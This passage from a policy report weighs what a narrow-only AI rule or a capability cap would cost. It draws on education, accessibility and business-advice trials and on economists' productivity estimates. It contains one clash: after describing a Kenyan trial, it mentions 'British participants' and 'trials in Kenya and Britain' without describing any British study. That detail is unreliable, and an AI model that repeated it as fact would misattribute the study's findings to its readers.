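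### Tutors and business advisers

The strongest evidence that assistants help people learn comes from a World Bank trial in Nigeria, which De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*. Secondary school students practised English after school for six weeks using Microsoft Copilot, then running on GPT-4, with teachers guiding the sessions. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations more than those of students outside the programme, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. Girls gained more than boys, and students who were already doing well gained more than the rest.

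The World Bank team equates the overall gains with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. That figure depends heavily on how little students were learning in an ordinary year. Unlike the comparison group, the students also got extra lessons with a teacher in the room, so some of the gain might have come without any AI.

Narrow software has produced similar gains. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) reports a trial of Mindspark, a program that adjusts exercises in school subjects to each student's level. After four and a half months at after-school centres in Delhi, students had gained 0.37 standard deviations in maths and 0.23 in Hindi. They too had help from people, and the programme lasted much longer than the one in Nigeria. Still, the Delhi trial suggests that a poor country could get much of the benefit of an AI tutor from software that teaches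 only the syllabus.

Freedom to ask anything can even get in the way of learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish students GPT-4 for maths practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without one, but scored 17 per cent lower in a later exam taken without help. A second group, whose version was instructed to give hints instead of answers, did better still in practice and about as well in the exam as students who had no chatbot. The restriction protected these students, but a narrow-only rule would forbid their version too, because it also ran on GPT-4.

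A syllabus for running a small business is much harder to write. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. On average, it made no detectable difference to their sales and profits. Entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well improved by about 15 per cent, while those with weaker businesses did about 8 per cent worse.

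The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. The British participants also had trouble picking out the good advice. If the result holds for newer models, taking the adviser away would hurt the stronger businesses and help the weaker ones. Bookkeeping or stock-control software could replace some of this advice, but a shopkeeper who asks why customers have stopped coming needs a tool that can consider prices, competitors and the state of the road outside.

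### Describing the world to blind people

Blind people had narrow AI tools long before ChatGPT. Microsoft's Seeing AI, a phone app from 2017, offered separate channels for reading text, scanning barcodes, recognising banknotes and other tasks. Each channel works well enough for its purpose, but the user has to choose between them, and someone who can't see whether they are holding a banknote or a receipt may not know which one to pick.

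Two small studies suggest that general models have improved apps that describe photos for blind and low-vision people. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications for Blind and Low Vision People* (Gonzalez Penuela et al., 2024), 16 people kept diaries for two weeks while using such an app and rated their satisfaction at 2.7 out of 5 on average. The following year, the team reported early results for an app built on a general model that handles both images and text. Satisfaction averaged 4.15 out of 5, and trust 3.75. The difference in satisfaction is large, but the later figures come from only 60 diary entries by six people, and neither study was a randomised comparison.

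Some participants trusted the newer app about the dosage of their medicine. This shows how useful the app is, but also how dangerous a confident mistake could be, since a blind user often has no easy way to check. A program that only reads labels might be safer for that job. But a user who has heard what is in a photo will often have another question, such as whether the shirt goes with the trousers or which button starts the washing machine.

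Deaf people would lose less under a narrow-only rule. Live captions depend on turning speech into text, which a narrow tool can do.

### Replacing one assistant with many tools

The table shows how far separate tools could go.

| What the person wants | Narrow tool | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| To read a letter in another language | Translation program | Explaining what the letter means for them and drafting a reply |
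| To practise maths or grammar | Tutoring software | Questions outside the syllabus |
| To decide whether to see a doctor | Symptom checker | Understanding the diagnosis or the medicine |
| To know what is in front of the camera | Text, barcode and banknote readers | Unfamiliar objects and follow-up questions |
| To keep a small shop going | Bookkeeping and stock software | Deciding what to change |
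| To write a difficult email | Spelling and grammar checker | Finding the right tone for the person who will read it |

Translation is the everyday use best suited to a specialist tool. In 2022 Meta released NLLB-200, a model that only translates and covers 200 languages, so translation, the biggest single use of general assistants in Pakistan, would largely survive without them. Information-seeking would partly survive too, since people could go back to ordinary search engines and read the results themselves.

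Developers could probably help users find the right tool by training a small program to sort requests into fifty or so categories and open the matching tool. The sorter would do only one thing, so a narrow-only rule might allow it.

A sorter doesn't help when a request belongs in several categories at once. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied conversations in which people mainly shared feelings, statements or reflections, which made up about a fifth of the total by the end of their data, a larger share than before. One of them read 100 such conversations from each country. Almost all included a request, usually about the personal details the user had shared. A user in Brazil pasted in a Bible verse, asked for an explanation, and then described a religious role that poor health was making difficult. A Bible tool could explain the verse and a symptom checker could help with the illness, but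 neither could help the person decide whether to give up the role. A Nigerian user had paid an online seller a large sum and then heard nothing. What to do next depends on the law, banking and how people behave when they are caught.

These are examples, and a single reader chose the themes, so they don't show how common such requests are. Many ordinary requests also fit one category but are too rare for anyone to build a tool for them. Each matters only to the person asking, but together they probably make up a large share of what people would miss.

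### Wrong answers and lonely users

Assistants also do harm, which a narrow-only rule would prevent but a capability cap would mostly allow. Before the American elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that 14 per cent of the answers in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got similar results on the website.

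The test shows that chatbots make these mistakes, but not that anyone missed a vote because of one. To know that, researchers would have to find out how many voters relied on a wrong answer and what they would otherwise have read or heard. The test is still a good argument for a narrow tool. An electoral office can publish a program that takes an address and returns the polling place and deadlines without composing sentences.

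The evidence on loneliness is harder to interpret. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which 404 Media reported in November 2026, found that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. AI friends may make young people lonelier, for example by taking up time they would have spent with others, but lonely young people may also be more likely to seek one out. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. About 93 per cent had at least one strong friendship in person, so few can have had only a chatbot for company.

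*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment that OpenAI and MIT ran with about 1,000 adults. People who used the chatbot most were lonelier at the end, but they chose how much to use it, so this result also can't establish that heavy use caused the loneliness. Everyone in the experiment had a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would be less lonely without one. The evidence is enough to justify caution about companions for children, but not to conclude that assistants make people lonely in general.

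### Who would miss the assistant

Everyday help gets the grade "lost" under a narrow-only rule. Translation, captions, school exercises and basic advice on whether to see a doctor would still be available, and some people might be better off with narrow versions of these. But nobody could build tools in advance for all the other everyday tasks, so people would lose help they already have.

Under a capability cap set above today's models, the grade is "preserved". Even a much lower cap would keep most of the benefits that researchers have measured, because the trials in Kenya and Nigeria used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. By Aguirre's figures, GPT-4 took about a fiftieth of the computing power that his cap would allow. People would miss out on whatever better assistants could have done later. A cap on autonomy might also rule out assistants that act for long periods without supervision, which would matter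 most to people who find it hard to fill in forms or make phone calls.

People in rich countries are more likely to use AI. Microsoft (2026) estimates that 27.5 per cent of working-age people in the Global North use AI, compared with 15.4 per cent in the South, and that the gap is widening. Anthropic found in 2025 that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's population, and people in Nigeria only a fifth as much as expected. OpenAI reports that poorer countries are catching up. Both trends can be true. If use rises from 20 to 30 per cent in a rich country and from 5 to 10 per cent in a poor one, the gap widens even though use has grown proportionally faster in the poor country. But people in poor countries often have fewer alternatives to AI. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, while the average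 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 3.9.

The same is true within a country. Losing an assistant would inconvenience someone who has a family doctor and a friend who practises law. But a tenant who can't afford a lawyer may have nobody else to ask about the landlord's letter, and a student whose parents left school at twelve may have nobody else to explain an essay question. These people also have the most to lose from a wrong answer, and the trials in Kenya and Britain suggest that access to an assistant doesn't guarantee they will benefit. Blind people have the clearest case for keeping general assistants, because choosing the right narrow tool often requires knowing what is in front of them.

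## Productivity growth across the economy

When an AI assistant lets an office worker finish a report in one hour instead of two, the employer gets more done for the same wages. If this happens in millions of offices, even people who never use the assistant can end up richer. Economists measure these gains as productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it rises when companies get more out of the workers and machines they already have, but not when they simply buy more machines.

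American productivity has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* Small changes in that rate matter because each year's growth builds on the last. A worker who produces $100 of goods an hour today would produce $181 an hour after 30 years of growth at 2 per cent. At 2.5 per cent, the figure would be $210, or 16 per cent more. People could take the difference as higher pay, better public services or shorter hours.

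A narrow-only rule could therefore be very expensive without anyone noticing the cost in any one year. The size of that cost depends on how much AI will add to growth, which economists disagree about widely, and on how much of that growth narrow tools could supply.

### Acemoglu's formula

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His formula for the gain in total factor productivity is

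gain = share of output in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

If companies spend 1 per cent of their budgets on handling invoices, and software makes that work a fifth cheaper, they free 0.2 per cent of their budgets for other uses.

Acemoglu took from earlier research that AI could affect tasks worth 19.9 per cent of the economy, and that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23 per cent of these within ten years. That leaves 4.6 per cent. Early experiments with AI assistants suggested that they cut labour costs by about 27 per cent on average. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4 per cent, and

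4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

This is the gain over a decade. The worker who would have produced $121.90 an hour after ten years would produce about $122.70 instead. Acemoglu thinks even this is too high, because the experiments tested fairly easy tasks, and he lowers his estimate to about 0.53 per cent. He expects GDP to rise more, by between 1.1 and 1.6 per cent.

If narrow tools can do half of the affected tasks, such as transcribing calls and inspecting parts, and a narrow-only rule prevents AI from doing the rest, the calculation becomes 2.3% × 14.4% = 0.33%, and the country forgoes the other 0.33 per cent. In a $30 trillion economy, that loss would be about $100 billion a year by the end of the decade, or roughly $300 per American. The half is a guess, and it may be too high, because the experiments behind the 27 per cent tested ChatGPT and a customer-service assistant, both of which ran on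 general language models.

The formula works well only for small changes. If a task accounts for a tenth of all costs and becomes 90 per cent cheaper, the formula gives a gain of 9 per cent. That is about right if companies need a fixed amount of the task for each unit they produce. But if they find so many new uses for the task that it still takes up a tenth of their spending, the gain is about 26 per cent.

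Acemoglu's estimate also misses new products. A treatment that doesn't exist yet has no share of today's output, so multiplying that share by any saving gives zero. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that he leaves out the most important channels in this way. It suggests that productivity growth could double if more fields of research could make advances with methods that use a lot of computing power. This is a fair objection to the estimate, but it doesn't count much against narrow tools, because AlphaFold and the AI weather models are examples of such methods.

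### Bigger answers from the same formula

Other economists have put different numbers into the formula. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) assumes that AI will affect a wider range of occupations, and more intensely, and estimates a gain of about 1.5 per cent by 2035. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned several of Acemoglu's choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* That comes to about 7 per cent over a decade.

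The highest estimate comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which reports experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. People with AI were 1.81 times as productive as people without it, and each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by another 8 per cent. If this continues for five years, the middle of the decade, workers with AI will be 2.75 times as productive, a gain of 175 per cent. Labour makes up 57 per cent of costs, so the estimate is

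19.9% × 175.1% × 57% = 20%

This estimate looks too high because it uses the productivity gain where Acemoglu's formula uses the time saved. Someone who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36 per cent of the original time, a saving of 64 per cent. With that figure, the estimate falls to about 7 per cent. It also assumes that companies will use AI for every task it could affect. If they use it for only 23 per cent of those tasks, as Acemoglu expects, the gain is 1.7 per cent. The first error therefore explains the largest part of the gap between this estimate and Acemoglu's. Most of the rest comes from how widely companies will use AI, and less from how good it is.

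| Estimate | Gain over about ten years | Forgone if narrow tools can do only half the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% | 0.33% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 7% | 3.5% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 20% | 10% |

### Ordinary work or research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will create most of its economic value by doing ordinary work, such as office administration, selling and IT support. They disagree with many people who would hold back general AI, who expect specialist tools to deliver the most important benefits through science. They also disagree with the heads of AI companies, who tend to talk about science first.

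American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. In official statistics, private companies' research and development (R&D) accounts for about 0.2 points of this. Erdil and Barnett add about the same for public research, which is smaller but spreads its benefits more widely. The total of 0.4 points is about a fifth of the growth. Roughly half came from capital deepening (giving workers more machines and buildings), and the rest from such things as better management and learning on the job.

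American companies spend about $1 trillion a year on research and $5 trillion on capital, and the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 10 per cent more labour would raise output by about 6 per cent, while 10 per cent more research would raise it by a fifth as much. So a company that could automate either would usually do better to automate general labour, because the economy spends more on it.

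They also doubt that AI will take over research first. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They expect AI to automate many more routine jobs before it can do all of that.

Erdil and Barnett think broad automation could eventually make the economy grow ten times as fast as it does now. If they are right, narrow scientific tools preserve only a small part of AI's economic value. Making research 50% more productive would be a remarkable success for these tools, but it would raise annual growth by only 0.2 percentage points. That is still three times Acemoglu's estimate for all of AI.

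Their argument has some problems when used against narrow tools. They concede that a technology that fully automated research, and did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. They also argue that AI developers will sell to other customers because a company that makes a discovery captures little of its value. That explains where the revenue will come from, but a discovery that earns its inventor little may still do a great deal of good. GDP is also a poor measure of health. A cheap pill that cured a common cancer would greatly improve people's lives while adding very little to sales.

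Narrow tools can also do plenty of ordinary work, such as sorting parcels, checking payments and transcribing meetings. But they struggle with jobs made up of many small, varied tasks, and a large share of office work is like that. An administrator may answer a complaint, correct a spreadsheet and rearrange a trip in one morning.

### The slowest task sets the pace

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, thinks AI may be the most important technology of the modern era, but he expects it to affect growth slowly because of what he calls weak links. Most production requires many different tasks, and a company that does one of them very well still has to wait for the others.

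If a job takes ten hours, half at a desk and half visiting customers, AI that does all the desk work instantly lets the worker finish twice as many jobs. Even a much better AI could not raise output further without taking on some of the visits. Output rises tenfold if AI can do nine of the ten hours, and a hundredfold if it can do all but six minutes, so nearly all of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit total output.

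Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti put this into a model. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks need each other. For two equally important tasks, A and B, with σ at one half, output is

Y = 2 / (1/A + 1/B)

If A and B are both 1, output is 1. If A rises to 100 and B stays the same, output is only 1.98.

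Jones and Tonetti apply the model to American history and find that automation has been central to growth. If people had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, the private economy would have lost essentially all its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. When they run the model forward, growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. They warn that these numbers are very preliminary. They asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated, and call this the weak link in their results.

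The history of automation is rather encouraging for supporters of narrow tools, because most of it came from machines and programs that each do one kind of job, such as combine harvesters, welding robots and payroll software. A country that allowed only narrow tools could presumably keep roughly its old rate of growth, but it would lose the acceleration that more general AI might bring. If Jones and Tonetti are right, that loss would be no more than about 4 per cent of output by 2040, which is a large sum but would not transform the economy. By 2060 it could be nearly a fifth of output.

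Critics think the model assumes too much delay. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each camp takes such bottlenecks. In the fastest scenario that Jones and Tonetti consider, the economy grows by 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 per cent, because its author expects automation to arrive earlier. The job with ten hours of work shows why forecasts differ so much. If one person expects AI and robots to do nine of those hours and another expects them to do nearly all ten, their predictions will differ by a factor of ten or more, even if they agree on everything else. General systems matter most for the last tasks, since many are too varied or too rare for anyone to build a dedicated machine.

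Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that slow adoption would delay the gains even if AI could already do the work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

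Baily, Byrne and colleagues are more confident that generative AI will raise productivity, but they too note that economies have usually been slow to absorb revolutionary technologies. Two years after that survey, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, still found most companies using AI lightly or not at all. They also report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption was growing rapidly.

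Slow adoption reduces the early economic losses from both policies, but it helps the capability cap more. If companies need twenty years to reorganise around the models they can already buy, a cap set above today's models would still leave them twenty years of improvements to make. Michael Webb's forecast, which Aguirre quotes, relies on much the same idea. A narrow-only rule would instead force companies to stop reorganising around general models and go back to looking for separate tools.

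### What the statistics show so far

American productivity growth has picked up. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* puts growth in output per hour at 1.3 per cent a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4 per cent since 2022. The latest official figure is 2.1 per cent for the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In that quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, but only 0.3 per cent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot, so the yearly figure is a better guide.

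OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so AI is one possible cause of the productivity growth. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, believes that companies have finished a phase of investing in AI and are starting to benefit from it. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data, and now thinks AI's gains are beginning to show. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. However, executives have an obvious reason to tell investors that their spending is paying off.

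Most of the detailed evidence, however, suggests that AI has contributed little to the recent improvement in productivity. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on overall productivity is still small and that the improvement probably reflects causes older than generative AI. According to Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026), the economist Ernie Tedeschi found that total factor productivity had hardly changed and that companies were getting more output by using their existing equipment more heavily. He found faster productivity growth in the industries that use AI most, but those industries were already ahead before the pandemic. Çakır Melek and Miller's *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (2026) found that a few industries accounted for most of the gains and that differences in AI use explained little of the overall change.

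The information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, is the best place to look for an early effect of AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's output per worker rose by 13.7 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17 per cent in the whole economy. But the sector has averaged 7.68 per cent a year since 2010, so only about six points of the rise are unusual. Some of that may come from selling AI services, which need huge data centres and few workers, rather than from using AI to do other work better. The sector employs only 1.8 per cent of American workers.

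Nobody can yet trace a measured gain specifically to general systems. The national accounts have no line for AI of any kind, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) explain in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, so they estimate its effect indirectly. Their main model links AI to higher productivity, but they treat this as an early result. Daniel Rock, an economist who has worked with Brynjolfsson, thinks the AI now showing up in the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is still too new to appear, according to Geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Much of that machine learning was narrow and was used to rank adverts, predict demand and catch fraud. If Rock is right, a rule allowing only narrow AI would keep most of the AI gains in today's statistics.

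General AI may still raise productivity growth across the economy. People who use it for individual tasks often finish them much faster, but most companies barely use it, so it can't yet have changed the whole economy. The grade for productivity growth is therefore "partly preserved". Narrow tools could probably keep growth near its past rate, but a share of any acceleration would be lost, and Erdil and Barnett would call that share most of the value. Under a capability cap, the loss would be small for the next decade or so. After that, it would depend on how much systems above the cap could have done.

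### Whose growth it is

Customers have usually gained far more from new technology than its inventors have. The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied their ideas and prices fell, so most of the rest went to consumers. If AI follows this pattern, forbidding general systems would cost the public far more than it would cost OpenAI's shareholders.

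AI could break the pattern of widely shared gains even if its inventors keep only 2 per cent of them. Nordhaus compared innovators with everybody else, a group that includes the owners of land, factories and data centres as well as people who live on their wages. Earlier machines still needed workers, so employers competed for workers and pay rose over time. If AI can do nearly everything a worker can, employers may have less reason to compete for workers, and more of the income would go to whoever owns the machines.

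In an economy that produces $100, workers might receive $60 and owners $40. If AI raises output to $150 after inflation and workers keep their 60 per cent share, they get $90. If their share falls to 30 per cent, they get $45, a quarter less than before, even though the economy has grown by half. A worker who owns no shares or property would then have been better off without the growth, unless the government passed some of it on. In that case, a rule allowing only narrow AI tools might leave workers with a larger share of a smaller total.

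Economists don't know whether owners or workers will end up with the income. Jones and Tonetti describe one future in which machines eventually do everything and owners receive all the income. In another, people keep a few tasks that nobody can automate, and wages take all the income because those tasks hold back everything else. Total output is much the same in both for the next 75 years, so we can't tell from growth figures alone which one we are in.

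Consumers are paying some of AI's costs before they see many of its benefits. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has raised the price of memory chips, that software prices have also risen, and that together these increases have added to inflation. If AI later makes services much cheaper to produce, competition should bring prices down. Freely available models may help, although Carollo and colleagues say few Americans use them so far. A narrow-only rule would probably relieve the pressure on chip prices fairly quickly, but consumers would also give up the cheaper services.

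The owners of the leading AI companies would lose the most per person from such a rule, because the value of these companies depends on selling general systems. Some owners are ordinary people with pensions, but rich households hold most shares. Makers of narrow tools would gain customers.

A country can get richer while some of its workers lose their jobs, and those workers often don't share in the gains. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effects on employment have so far been small and mixed, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. They expect most of the change to come later. Workers who keep their jobs may not be sharing in the present boom either. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) reports that wages are failing to keep up with inflation. In it, Nicole Cervi, an economist at Wells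 Fargo, says that workers don't seem to be benefiting from the strong growth in output and productivity. A rule allowing only narrow AI tools would protect some jobs, but those tools also replace workers.

Taxpayers generally benefit from growth, because a larger economy can pay for pensions and hospitals at lower tax rates. But the American federal government gets most of its revenue from taxes on personal income and payrolls, and only about a tenth from taxes on company profits. If income moved from wages to profits, revenue could grow more slowly than the economy just as more people needed help. Governments could tax profits or land more heavily, though companies can move profits abroad more easily than most workers can move.

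Poorer countries have the most to gain from higher productivity. Differences in productivity account for about two-thirds of the gap in income per person between countries, according to *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025). But more of their people farm, build or trade in markets, where a language model can do less of the work, so the same formula would give them a smaller gain than it gives the United States. Most of the companies that own the leading models are American or Chinese, and Kenya's government can't easily tax their profits to help a clerk who has lost her job. Kenya would gain mainly as a customer, through cheaper advice and software for its businesses and clinics. Some narrow tools already bring such gains at very low cost, as the monsoon forecasts did in India, but a small firm that can't afford an accountant, a lawyer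 and a programmer would get more from one general system that can do some of each job.
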